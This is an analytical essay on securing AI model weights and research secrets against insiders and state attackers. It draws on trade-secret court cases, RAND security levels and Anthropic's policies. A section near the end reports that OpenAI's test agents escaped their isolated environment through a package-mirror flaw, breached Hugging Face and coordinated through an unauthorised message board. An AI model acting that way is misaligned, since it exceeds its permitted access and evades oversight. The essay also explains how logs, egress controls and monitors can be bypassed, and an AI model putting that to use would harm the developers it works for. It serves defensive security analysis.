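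Google discovered the earlier uploads on about 29 December, after learning that Ding had pitched Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. The Wire China reports that a tip alerted Google's security staff, who then found the uploads in the activity logs of his work laptop. The discovery came 587 days after the first upload and 241 days after the last in the series.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes trial evidence that Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December. That puts the download in the three weeks between his signed statement that he had no such files and the tip. If Google had searched his old logs on 8 December, it would have known about the first series of uploads before the download.

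A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts but upheld the theft verdict. He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). On 1 September he sentenced Ding to a year in prison less one day, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the US government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026).

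Ding is near the upper edge of this tier. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes Chhabria's August ruling that the theft was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that the same judge called it a "systematic, brazen effort" at sentencing. Both descriptions are partly accurate. Ding continued the theft for almost a year and had a colleague scan his badge so that he seemed to be in the office, but he used nothing more sophisticated than a note-taking app and ordinary cloud storage. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that his lawyer told the jury he never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents.

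### The files from xAI

Xuechen Li was one of the first 20 or so engineers at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and helped train its Grok models. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that on 25 July 2025 he copied confidential files from his work laptop to storage he controlled. He had already accepted a job at OpenAI when he resigned three days later, and he left xAI on 1 August.

xAI says he compressed and renamed the files before uploading them, and deleted his browser history and system logs. It found the copying on 11 August, in a routine review of records from software that detects data leaving the company. That was 17 days after the copying and 10 days after he had left. Li's deletions did not remove these records, presumably because the software stored them somewhere other than his laptop. According to xAI, Li admitted the theft in writing with his lawyer present.

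The complaint describes the stolen material only as "cutting-edge AI technologies". heise online's *No plausible claim*, relaying Reuters, reports that Li allegedly admitted taking xAI's entire source code.

xAI also sued OpenAI in a separate case. Judge Rita Lin dismissed that suit in February 2026 and again on 15 June. She ruled that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to take trade secrets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). Neither ruling decided the claims against Li himself, so xAI's account of what he did is still a set of allegations.

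| Theft | Taken from | Sent to | How the company found out | Delay after the first copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, 2022–23 | Google's internal files, through his work laptop | Personal Google Cloud account | A tip about his start-up, then a search of old logs | 587 days |
| Ding, December 2023 | Google's network | Second personal account | Google detected the upload | 6 days at most |
| Li, July 2025 (alleged) | Work laptop | Personal storage | Routine review of security logs | 17 days |

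### Do the usual losses happen outside the cluster?

Both engineers used company laptops, and neither needed to run anything on a research cluster. Two older cases from the same region look similar. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer on Google's self-driving cars who later became an Uber executive, downloaded thousands of files from a password-protected internal server, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Prosecutors said he took a trade secret "on his way out the door". The department's *Former Broadcom Engineer Sentenced To Eight Months In Prison* describes Peter Kim, who took trade secrets before leaving the chip maker Broadcom and consulted them at a Chinese start-up.

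Four cases show that the pattern is common, but not how common. Court records include only the thefts that a company noticed and chose to report or sue over, and a developer that lost weights to an employee might prefer to settle quietly.

The thieves' motives also explain some of the pattern. Ding wanted to build a computing platform, so the design of Google's platform was worth more to him than a finished model. Someone moving to a rival can quietly use a training method they remember, but could hardly run their old employer's model there without colleagues noticing. The claim that losses usually happen on laptops and company accounts is therefore well supported for documents and code, but there is too little evidence to judge it for weights.

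### What the controls would have done in these cases

A stricter sandbox would not have affected either theft, because the engineers were not running jobs. Default-deny rules on the cluster would not have stopped the uploads, which started elsewhere. Google restricted the most sensitive documents to staff whose work related to them, but Ding was one of those staff.

A developer could apply the same egress rules to laptops. This would stop uploads to unapproved storage sites, and xAI's software evidently recorded Li's transfer without blocking it. The rules would have been less useful against Ding, who uploaded to Google's own cloud service, Google Cloud. A filter on domain names cannot distinguish a work account there from a private one, so the developer would also need an inspecting proxy or something equivalent on the laptop. A bandwidth cap would have made no difference, because 2,000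 pages of plain text is only about 6 MB.

### Weights that never leave the cluster

Cluster controls do much more against an opportunistic insider who wants weights. Suppose a researcher who is about to leave wants a copy of a 1 TB model. If staff can download weights to their laptops, she can copy the model over a fast office connection in an afternoon, without any special skill, and take the laptop home.

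If the weights exist only inside the cluster and its egress rules treat laptops as outside, a departing employee can't simply download them to her laptop. Even if she finds a permitted route, a cap of 1 GB a day lets out only 14 GB during a two-week notice period, or 1.4% of a 1 TB file. Compressing the weights would speed this up, but it takes more skill and GPU time than an opportunist is likely to put in.

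Staff usually work on a cluster through a remote terminal, so she could also print the weights to her screen as text and save the output. At 100 kilobytes a second, which is fast for text, a 1 TB file would take about 116 days, longer than an opportunist would spend.

Smaller models are easier to take. An insider could copy out a 60 GB model, compressed fourfold for everyday use, in 15 days without exceeding the cap. Staff also have good reasons to want small models on their laptops, so a developer has to decide which ones it is willing to risk losing.

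The controls need to be in force all the time, because cutting off access when someone resigns is too late. Li allegedly copied the files three days before he resigned, and Ding's last known upload from Google's network came 24 days before he resigned. Expiring permissions also help, because they can keep a researcher whose project ended in March from opening its weights in July.

### Records and deterrence

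A blocked upload leaves a record that can identify the person, the job, the destination and the time. This is more useful than a record of a successful upload because the company still has sole possession of the data. After Li's alleged theft, for example, xAI sent him a demand letter on the day it found the copying, but says he changed the password of the account holding the files that same day.

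The record identifies a person only if each job runs under an individual's name. Shared accounts are convenient for research teams, but they let security staff narrow a job down only to the people who use the account.

Most blocked uploads will be innocent. If each of 1,000 employees tried to upload to a forbidden site by mistake once a year, the security team would see about four alerts per working day, while a real theft attempt might come once in several years. The team can narrow down the alerts by looking for other signs of theft, such as repeated attempts, renamed files or a resignation soon afterwards.

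Such records would make it easy to search each leaver's transfers on the day they give notice. That search would have exposed Li's alleged copying on 28 July, while he was still an employee, instead of two weeks later. The search also has to go back far enough. A 90-day search when Ding resigned would have found the December upload, which Google already knew about, but missed the main series of uploads, which had ended 238 days earlier.

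There is much less evidence that such records deter people from trying. No published study appears to measure how often staff abandon a theft because they expect to be caught. In the court cases, Ding's use of Apple Notes and Li's alleged deletion of logs suggest that both expected someone to look, and that they hid the copying because of this instead of giving it up. Li's alleged theft also came 16 months after prosecutors publicly charged Ding with a very similar one.

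However, court records include only people whom nothing deterred, so these cases can't show how many colleagues considered copying files and decided against it.

Punishment has been fairly light and slow. Trade secret theft carries up to 10 years in prison per count, but Kim received eight months, Ding just under a year and Levandowski 18 months. Ding's sentence came more than four years after his first upload. His lawyers argued that the publicity and his ruined career were enough to deter others. Chhabria disagreed, saying deterrence was one reason he found a sentence without prison "hard to swallow". Judging by reports of the hearing, neither view was based on measured effects.

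Blocking an upload works even if the person does not fear being caught. Deterrence matters more on laptops and company accounts, where staff need to send many files to many places and the developer often has to rely on records alone.

### Ideas that fit into a conversation

An employee can take some information without sending it over the network. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied what they call algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. They identify 44 attack vectors in nine categories, compared with 38 vectors in RAND's 2024 report on model weights. An employee can write down an insight in a few lines of code or explain it in a brief conversation.

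These ideas are very valuable. According to the study, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival with a full year's improvements could train an equally good model with about a third of the computing power. The gain from stealing secret methods would be smaller, because developers publish some of their methods.

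Egress rules cannot stop a researcher from telling a friend about confidential work or photographing a screen with a private phone, even if the firewall denies traffic by default and a proxy inspects every upload. The study also counts accidental leaks, such as a careless remark at a conference, among the major risks.

The law also gives limited help. In dismissing xAI's suit against OpenAI, Judge Lin treated questions about a candidate's past projects as a routine part of hiring, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*. She worried that employers might otherwise face liability whenever they asked about earlier work. But a candidate who answers such questions honestly can still reveal a good idea.

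Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, matched to the same five attacker categories as the levels for weights. The levels are cumulative:

- **ISL1 and ISL2** consist largely of ordinary good practice, including giving staff access only to what they need.
- **ISL3** adds formal classification of information, a programme for spotting insider threats, and divided networks.
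- **ISL4 and ISL5** call for isolated facilities, intensive vetting, and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication.

A developer can choose different levels for its weights and its ideas, for example level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights.

The main principle throughout is compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that few people hold all of it. This limits what opportunists can take, because they take what they can already open, and it might have reduced both thefts. Li was responsible for components across all of xAI's technology, which is common in a company of 20 engineers and harder to justify in a large one. Ding worked mainly on GPU software but could also open detailed specifications for Google's TPU chips. A narrower division might have kept those from him, but it would not have protected the GPU documents he needed for his job.

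Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that access to a model's weights can reveal some of the methods behind it, so protecting weights also protects some ideas. But a researcher who has never had permission to open the weights may still know how the company trained the model.

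## Determined insiders with privileged access

A determined insider with privileged access may run the sandboxes, edit the allowlist, read the security logs or have approval to load the developer's best model. They can plan a theft for months and know which alerts the security team reads. Extra isolation does little against such a person, because they either control it or already work inside it. RAND advises developers aiming for SL3 to assume that an attacker has unexpected access, for instance because the attacker works for the developer. The most useful protections prevent anyone from completing a theft alone.

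### What each role can do alone

Suppose the researcher's fine-tuning job runs on a cluster with strong sandboxes, a default-deny firewall and a bandwidth cap. Four groups of staff could each defeat some of these controls alone. The table assumes each group has only the access its work requires.

| Role | What they can switch off or bypass alone | What still stands in their way |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster administrator | The sandbox, the machine's own firewall, file permissions on shared storage | Filters and caps that other staff run elsewhere on the network |
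| Security engineer | The allowlist, the proxy's rules, the cap, the alerts | No permission to open the weights |
| Researcher with weight access | Nothing, but needs no bypass to read the weights | Egress controls, which she cannot edit |
| Cloud or data-centre staff | Network controls, by carrying hardware in or out | Encrypted storage, locks, cameras and colleagues |

Sandboxes are weak against cluster administrators because they only protect the host from the job. Even if the job runs in its own virtual machine, whoever controls the host can usually read the job's memory, where the weights are unencrypted during training. An administrator can also start a new container that mounts the weights folder.

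A security engineer can add a storage site to the allowlist for an hour. Staff often ask for exceptions, so the change may look routine. The engineer still needs something inside the cluster that can read the weights, such as an accomplice's job or a malicious package that the engineer approved for the internal mirror.

A researcher who can read the weights still has to get them past the egress controls, so isolation is more effective against her than against the people who administer it.

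Data-centre staff may work for a cloud company and never log in to the cluster. They can copy data to a portable drive or plant a device that lets someone else in. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a computer.

At a small company, one engineer may look after the machines, the firewall and the logs. That engineer could read the weights, open a route out and delete the evidence.

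### Where Anthropic draws the line

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard covers "basic" insiders but leaves out "sophisticated" ones and those working for a state. Anthropic defines the first two terms by access, not skill. A sophisticated insider has persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request time-limited access, while a basic insider has neither kind of access. A new researcher who can request an hour of access is therefore a sophisticated insider, even if she knows nothing about security.

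Anthropic's exclusion of insiders from ASL-3 used to be narrower. The October 2024 *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, as reproduced in AGORA, a public archive of AI governance documents, lists internal employees among the groups that ASL-3 covers. According to Anthropic, the text before May 2025 explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On 14 May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, the company amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

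Anthropic called this short edit a minor revision, but it means the standard no longer covers any employee with approved access to the weights. Anthropic justifies leaving out the most capable outside attackers by saying the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. That reason applies better to an intelligence service than to an employee, who might sell or publish the weights.

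Anthropic's 2026 Risk Reports still exclude these insiders. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July 2026, is organised around the Frontier Safety Roadmap and those reports, with the safety levels moved to an appendix.

Anthropic has controls that apply directly to these employees, including the approval system for access to weights described below. The exclusion means only that the company does not claim these controls would stop a determined insider.

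### Do a hosting partner's staff count as insiders?

Anthropic's models also run on machines owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. While the May 2025 wording was in force, an outside critic argued publicly that this put Anthropic in breach of its own policy. The standard promises protection against corporate espionage teams, but a senior executive at a cloud company could give such a team almost unlimited physical access to machines that process the weights. The critic thought the insider exclusion did not apply, because most readers would take "insiders" to mean Anthropic's employees and perhaps its contractors.

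The critic considered such a theft unlikely, estimating a roughly 6% chance that any of the three companies would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. The critic's main objection was about how many people the exclusion covers. The critic had assumed that 50 to 100 people counted as sophisticated insiders, but the number would be 2,000 to 3,000 if everyone with access to the machines counted.

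An Anthropic staff member first replied that the scenario was out of scope. People with authorised access are hard to defend against wherever they work, and companies have their own reasons to vet them well and keep their numbers small. The staff member also doubted that executives would approve a theft of this kind.

In later replies, the staff member read "sophisticated insiders" more narrowly, as covering only people with authorised access to the weights themselves, and did not know why the policy referred to systems that process the weights. On this reading, a partner's technician who can touch a machine but isn't permitted to open the weights is not a sophisticated insider, and so remains within the policy's scope. The staff member believed that Anthropic was highly protected against such people, but had not seen every detail of how the company checked its partners' security.

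The critic seems right about the wording. A definition based on access to machines covers many technicians who don't come to mind when a list names "internal employees". It is less clear whether a technician could take the weights. Another participant pointed out that Amazon designed its Nitro servers so that its own staff could not read customers' data, and that the security firm NCC Group had reviewed the design and found no gaps. The critic answered that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of success. RAND offers some support for this, since it noted in 2024 that the memory protection then available on GPUs did not defend against physical attacks.

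Anthropic requires hosting partners to have controls equivalent to its own, including code review by several people, audit logs, protections against insiders and approval before anyone deploys a model. These controls would make it difficult for one technician to act alone, but would do less to stop an executive who can order several technicians to cooperate.

### Two thefts from protected networks

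In two criminal cases, a privileged insider stole hacking tools, not model weights, from a network that already had strong isolation.

Joshua Schulte was a CIA software developer who helped build hacking tools, which the agency kept on a development network with no internet connection. According to prosecutors, managers took away his administrator rights in April 2016 after he used them to regain control of a project. He still had a working login key and a snapshot of one server from before the change. On 20 April he restored the snapshot, regaining his old rights, and copied backup files. He then reversed the restoration and deleted logs.

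WikiLeaks began publishing the material 321 days later, on 7 March 2017, which is how the CIA learned of the loss. A jury convicted Schulte in 2022, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison for this and unrelated crimes.

The agency's 2017 internal review found that staff had shared administrator passwords and that the network had no effective controls on removable storage. The review estimated that he took between 180 GB and 34 TB. The network had kept outsiders away from the tools, but it did not require a second person to approve restoring an old snapshot.

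Peter Williams was the general manager of Trenchant, a division of the American defence contractor L3Harris that develops hacking tools for the United States and its allies. In October 2025 he pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets. Over about three years he had taken at least eight components of such tools and sold them to a Russian broker that advertises the Russian government as a customer. Prosecutors put the company's loss at $35 million.

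According to the court filings, Williams had "super-user" access, which let him see the activity and logs on the company's secure network, and he copied the components to a portable hard drive. When the company learned that one of its products had leaked, it put him in charge of the investigation.

A firewall, an allowlist or a bandwidth cap would not have stopped a thief carrying a drive. The stolen components were presumably far smaller than a frontier model's weights, but those can fit on a portable drive too.

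Two convictions cannot show how often isolation fails against insiders, because court records would omit any administrator who considered a theft but gave up because the room had cameras and the machines had no usable ports. The weaknesses that mattered in these cases were old credentials that still worked, logs that the thief could read or delete, and storage devices that could leave the building.

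RAND cites a US Department of Defense finding that in almost 40% of cases that led to convictions for employee exfiltration, people had seen worrying behaviour before the arrest. Because reporting it to a manager does not help if the manager is the thief, RAND's SL4 benchmark includes instructions for going outside the company, for example to the FBI, to report suspected access when a senior official is involved.

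### Requiring a second person

Two-party control is a rule that a sensitive action needs another person's approval. In Anthropic's version, an employee who needs access to weights must:

1. authenticate with a physical security key;
2. give a reason for the request;
3. get approval from a second person at the time of the request.

The permission expires automatically after a limited period. Someone who steals one employee's account cannot open the weights with it, and an employee acting alone needs to persuade someone else to grant the permission.

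The approver sees the request but may not see what happens afterwards. A researcher with a genuine fine-tuning project can get approval for it, then run code that copies the weights to another folder. Approvers may also stop reading requests carefully if they see dozens a day, or feel unable to refuse their own manager. An attacker who controls two people's accounts can use one to make a request and the other to approve it.

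The rule is much weaker if it covers only the weights, because a cluster administrator who can read a job's memory can get them without asking for access. The developer also has to require approval for changes to the sandbox, the allowlist, the bandwidth cap and the approval system itself. RAND's SL3 benchmark requires at least two people to approve updates to sensitive code, and warns against workarounds such as a "force submit" button or editing the files directly. Restoring a backup needs the same approval, because Schulte regained his rights that way.

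Anthropic requires additional reviews for some changes to its security infrastructure code and assigns teams to own the most critical parts. It uses its own model, Claude, to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. This saves reviewers' time, but a malicious engineer might try to make a dangerous change look routine.

At SL4, RAND adds a delay of at least 24 hours between proposing and accepting a change to the code that controls access to the weights, so that several people can see the change. Otherwise someone who controls a few employees' computers could propose and approve a change overnight. RAND also says that no individual or pair should be able to physically reach the machines without further approval.

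Time limits on access reduce the number of people who could open the weights on any given day. Under RAND's SL3 benchmark, nobody has persistent access. The limit has to apply to everything that came with the permission, including open sessions, login keys and saved copies of servers. Otherwise, a researcher whose approval ends at 5 p.m. can keep reading the weights through a program she started at 4.

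### Interfaces that never hand over the weights

Someone approved to work with the weights can still copy them, so RAND's SL3 benchmark gives even authorised users no direct read access. They instead work with the weights through software that the security team has judged difficult to use for copying them. RAND describes three designs for such software.

In the first design, the weights stay on a server that offers a few fixed functions. For fine-tuning, one function accepts the researcher's inputs and returns the outputs of the model's final layer. Another accepts gradients, which are numbers showing how each output should change to reduce the error, and passes them back through the model. The researcher can train the model without opening a weight file.

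The security team has to check what each function reveals over many calls. A function that returns one weight per call could expose the whole model if a program calls it a trillion times. RAND warns that an engineer could also extract the weights from a function that lets users choose how the model's error is calculated and then returns the result.

The second design lets researchers run any code in a closed environment and limits what comes out. RAND suggests limiting total output to less than 1% of the size of the weights per year, and gives an example of 400 KB an hour, or 3.5 GB a year. It also suggests that each approved researcher could have a quota of 1 GB a month, with perhaps 50 accounts having such a quota.

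For a 1 TB model, fifty full personal quotas would release 600 GB a year, or 60% of the file, so the developer has to enforce the 1% total as well. The personal quota works well against a lone researcher, who would need 83 years to take the whole file, or about five years with 16-fold compression. Without the total limit, an administrator who could use all 50 accounts would need only about five weeks to take the compressed copy. The people who issue accounts should therefore not be able to raise the total limit.

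The third design puts the weights on an isolated computer in a secure room. Researchers can do whatever they want with the weights there, but no one may bring a phone, drive or other storage device in or out. The design suits unusual experiments, and it would have blocked Williams's method if guards had enforced it. It is expensive and hard to extend to many people.

RAND noted that many existing research tools, including popular software for debugging models and studying their internals, fit none of the three designs because they give the user the full weights. A developer whose researchers depend on such tools must rewrite the tools, move the work into a secure room, or accept that those researchers can copy the weights.

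The servers behind these interfaces also need administrators. With confidential computing, the processor protects a job's memory so that even the host's administrator cannot read it. In RAND's recommended arrangement for SL4, the key that decrypts the weights never leaves the protected area, and the hardware runs only code that the developer has audited and signed. That code can output the model's replies but not the weights.

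The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing would be a major improvement, although the technology for GPUs was not ready for production in mid-2024. It would take away the cluster administrator's main advantage. Whoever signs the code would then have that power, so signing also needs a second person.

### Logs that the administrator cannot alter

An administrator who can delete records can hide a theft for months. At SL2, RAND already recommends storing records of access to the weights in a system that accepts new entries but no edits. If ordinary software enforces this restriction, whoever administers the log server may be able to switch it off. At SL4, RAND recommends enforcing it in hardware, for example by sending the records through a data diode to a separate network. The cluster's administrators could then add entries but not change earlier ones.

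Privileged insiders could still stop a machine from sending records, so the log system should raise an alarm when a machine goes quiet. Different people should run the cluster and read its logs, and a leak inquiry needs an investigator who had no access to the stolen material, but Trenchant met neither condition.

Logging alone does not block anything, so someone copying the weights to a portable drive could finish before anyone looks at the alert. Logs help more if they trigger automatic action, such as ending a session when a program reads far more of the weights than its task requires.

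RAND recommends deterring theft by telling employees that the company monitors their use of the weights. At SL4, it also recommends hiding some monitoring from most employees, since people who know about all the alarms can plan around them. Another option is a honeypot, such as a fake copy of the weights that triggers an alert if anyone opens it. Many experts consider honeypots ineffective, and the engineer who installed one would know it was fake.

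### How many people can reach the weights

RAND's experts disagreed about whether a developer must limit access to the low tens of people. RAND's SL3 benchmark is more permissive, allowing up to 100 people to run their own code under output limits, 50 to use the isolated room and 20 to make full copies.

To illustrate the risk, suppose each person with access independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of deciding to steal the weights. This rate is invented, because nobody has measured it.

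| People with access | Chance that at least one decides to steal in a year | Chance that at least two do |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 95% | 80% |
| 100 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 2% | 0.02% |

Cutting the group with access from 100 people to 20 reduces the chance of a lone thief about fivefold. Keeping all 100 but requiring two willing thieves for any theft reduces the chance of theft about twentyfold. This supports the experts who thought a drastic cut unnecessary, provided two-party control works as intended.

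In practice it works less well than the table suggests. Colleagues are not independent, because one can recruit another, and a thief may need only a careless approver, not a willing one. Each of these failures moves the risk from the right-hand column towards the middle one, where the size of the group matters much more. The case for keeping the group to the low tens is therefore strongest for people who can make full copies or change the controls, since one approver's mistake there could expose everything.

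RAND thinks restricted interfaces greatly ease the conflict between security and productivity by letting many researchers use a model without being able to copy it. A count of the people who can access the weights also has to include everyone who could bypass the interface. If 20 researchers are approved to read the weights and another 40 administrators can read the memory of any job, 60 people have access to the weights.

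## State operators and other attackers with zero-days

An intelligence service can recruit an administrator, or gain an administrator's rights by exploiting a zero-day in the software that runs the sandbox or the firewall. Sandboxing and egress filters are weakest against this kind of attacker, because any software may contain a flaw that only the attacker knows about. Protection depends on how many separate barriers the attacker must get through, how many of them are hardware, and whether the network connects to the outside at all.

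### What a zero-day does to a software boundary

Sandboxes and firewalls rely on programs that decide what a job may do and what traffic may pass. An attacker who finds a flaw in one of these programs can send it unexpected input that makes it run the attacker's instructions with the program's privileges. If that program enforces the rule against reading other jobs' memory, the attacker can then bypass the rule.

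The defender may see nothing unusual. The configuration does not change, so a review of it finds no error. The isolation tests described earlier still pass because a harmless test job does not exploit the flaw. Vulnerability scanners find only flaws that someone has already reported.

Even virtual machines, the strongest of the three grades of sandbox, have failed in this way. In March 2025 Broadcom fixed three flaws in its VMware products and said it had information suggesting that attackers were already exploiting them. Someone with administrator rights inside a virtual machine could combine the flaws to take control of the host. On a research cluster, a thief who controlled one job could then reach every job on the machine, including any that holds weights. The small virtual machines that suit research jobs contain much less code than VMware's products, so they are presumably harder to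 escape.

Attackers may also escape a sandbox without exploiting a flaw in the sandbox's own code. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's yearly review of zero-days, analysed escapes from web browsers' sandboxes in 2025. All of them went through the operating system or the device's hardware, and none exploited a flaw in the browser's generic sandbox code. Two used flaws in software for phones' graphics processors. The host's GPU driver is a similar weak point for research containers.

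Attackers often target firewalls and other security products. Google counted 43 zero-days in business products in 2025, 21 of them in security and networking products. Just over half of the zero-days it attributed to state espionage groups were in such appliances or other devices at the edge of a network. Most edge devices cannot run the monitoring software that companies install on ordinary computers, so an intruder there is hard to spot. An attacker who takes over the device that enforces a default-deny rule can let the weights through.

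### Who has zero-days

Google tracked 90 zero-days exploited in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. These are minimum figures because they include only attacks that were detected and disclosed. SecurityWeek's *Google* reports that fewer than half of the 2025 cases have been attributed to any attacker.

Among the zero-days that Google could attribute in 2025, it linked more to commercial surveillance companies, which sell spyware to governments and other customers, than to traditional state espionage groups. This was the first time that had happened since Google began tracking. It linked at least 10 to Chinese espionage groups and 9 to groups that were probably or certainly after money, up from 5 each in 2024. It linked none to North Korea, down from 5.

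Criminals can use a zero-day on a large scale. An extortion group was exploiting one in Oracle's business software by 9 August 2025, weeks before Oracle released a fix. The group later emailed executives at many organisations, claiming to have stolen their data.

RAND's scores for a single zero-day, 4 for OC3 and 5 for OC4 and OC5, already reflected this in 2024. The scores differ more for what RAND calls direct access to zero-days at scale, meaning a ready supply of them, with 2 for OC3, 4 for OC4 and 5 for OC5. RAND's experts disagreed widely about these scores, but the reasoning behind them is still persuasive, because a state that has already paid to find a flaw can use it in many operations at little extra cost.

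### AI models as a source of zero-days

AI may be making single zero-days easier to find. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) described how someone had used OpenAI's o3 model, in the same month as the talk, to find a zero-day in the Linux kernel, which plain containers share with their host. Until then, experts had considered this fairly difficult for a model.

In July 2026 OpenAI's own models went much further. OpenAI was testing their hacking skills, with reduced safeguards, in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. The models acted as agents, running programs themselves to carry out long tasks. According to OpenAI's technical report, they exploited a previously unknown flaw in the internal package mirror and then broke into Hugging Face's systems.

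The mirror was Artifactory, a commercial product, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face, in a passage that Willison quotes, calls it one of the agent's main permitted routes to the internet. An allowlist could not have stopped this step, because the attack went through a service on the list. The agents used another company's infrastructure as a base and continued the attack for about five days, until 13 July. OpenAI says the agents also compromised parts of its internal research infrastructure.

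The developer had chances to intervene in May, when the agents used the mirror in unexpected ways to send each other messages, and in early July, when they compromised it and caused an outage. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Defenders can't see a zero-day in advance, but they can often see the activity around it, and a team that treats an unexplained outage in a boundary service as a possible attack may catch the intruder early.

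Three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, spent a total of six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour and reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents had coordinated the attack through an unauthorised shared message board. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the researchers to look only at 7 to 13 July, so their review is good evidence about the attack but weaker evidence about how OpenAI handled the earlier warnings.

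The incident shows that an attacker no longer needs a state's specialists to exploit an unknown flaw in a widely used product. It does not prove that an ordinary criminal can do the same, because the main model involved was a highly capable one that OpenAI used only for research and ran on its own computers. The incident also gives thieves another reason to steal model weights, since they could use a stolen model to look for more flaws.

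Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws first, and Google expects AI to speed up both attackers and defenders. But a fix protects a cluster only after someone installs it, which is another reason to exempt security updates from any delay on new packages.

### What still sets states apart

A single zero-day is now weak evidence that an attacker is a state. RAND's table suggests better markers in the eight attack vectors that score 1 for OC3 and higher for OC4, none of which is about zero-days. They include placing agents as job candidates, gaining leverage over the organisation, getting past physical access controls, defeating tamper-resistant hardware and breaking in with weapons.

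| Attack vector | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a single zero-day | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Direct access to zero-days at scale | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing an agent as a job candidate | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Tampering with services and equipment that the developer uses | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Direct physical access to sensitive systems | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Digital access to an air-gapped network | 2 | 2 | 4 |

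States combine these methods because each one solves a problem that the others leave. For example, an intelligence service might place an agent as a researcher at an AI developer. She can run jobs on the cluster, so nobody has to break in from the internet, but her account cannot open the best model's weights. One of her jobs uses a zero-day to escape the sandbox and take over the host, where another job has the weights in memory. The bandwidth cap would make sending them out slow and risky, so a bribed data-centre technician carries them out on a drive.

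A state can also get in through a supplier, by planting code in a server or network switch before delivery. Sandboxes and egress rules that run on the tampered machine cannot be trusted to restrain that code.

Each use of a zero-day also risks revealing the flaw to the vendor, which would spoil it for the attacker's other operations. A state often doesn't need one. Exploiting flaws that the vendor has fixed but the victim hasn't patched scores 5 for both OC4 and OC5, as does social engineering (tricking staff). The developer has to close these easier routes first, because a stronger sandbox doesn't stop an attacker from logging in with a stolen password.

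RAND's analysis mostly concerns foreign governments working in secret. RAND warns that protecting weights is much harder for a developer whose own country's intelligence services have a history of using state power for cyber or physical operations at home.

### How far an air gap helps

An air gap removes the network paths that egress filters are meant to control. An attacker who cannot send traffic to a firewall or proxy cannot exploit a zero-day in it, and malicious code inside the cluster has no connection for sending weights out.

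An air gap does not keep everything out. RAND scores digital access to air-gapped networks at 2 for OC3 and OC4 but 4 for OC5, which means a state's top-priority operation has a 60–80% chance of getting in. Unlike most of the scores in the table, these are for a victim that has an air gap. The best-known example of malware crossing one is Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, which damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme although the computers controlling them had no internet connection. Someone has to carry software updates, data and spare parts into any isolated network, and these can contain malicious code.

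Stuxnet had to get into an air-gapped network but did not need to bring much out. A weight thief also has to bring out the weights, which is much harder, because malware may fit in a few megabytes while the weights of a frontier model fill terabytes. The thief needs a person with a disk, a hidden transmitter or a forgotten connection to move them across the air gap. An air gap therefore seems more valuable for protecting weights than its score of 4 alone suggests, but that value depends on guards, searches and regular tests for unintended connections.

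### RAND's SL4 and SL5 measures

RAND based SL4 on the assumption that software and general-purpose hardware can no longer be trusted at the most critical points. The benchmark therefore calls for storing weights on an isolated system with hardware-enforced output limits, and for using specialised hardware at every external interface.

Other SL4 measures reduce what a zero-day could reach. Staff devices have few functions, and only approved programs may run, especially in sandboxes. The developer audits the source code of the hardware in its devices. Its security team can find zero-days and has experience with intelligence agencies. The developer also vets investors and others with influence over it, and occasionally tests employees' integrity.

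RAND also calls for two independent layers of security between an attacker and the weights at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. To illustrate why, suppose each layer requires a separate flaw and the attacker has the same chance of getting through each one.

| Independent layers | Chance of passing all, at 70% per layer | Chance of passing all, at 90% per layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 90% |
| 2 | 49% | 81% |
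| 4 | 24% | 66% |
| 8 | 6% | 43% |

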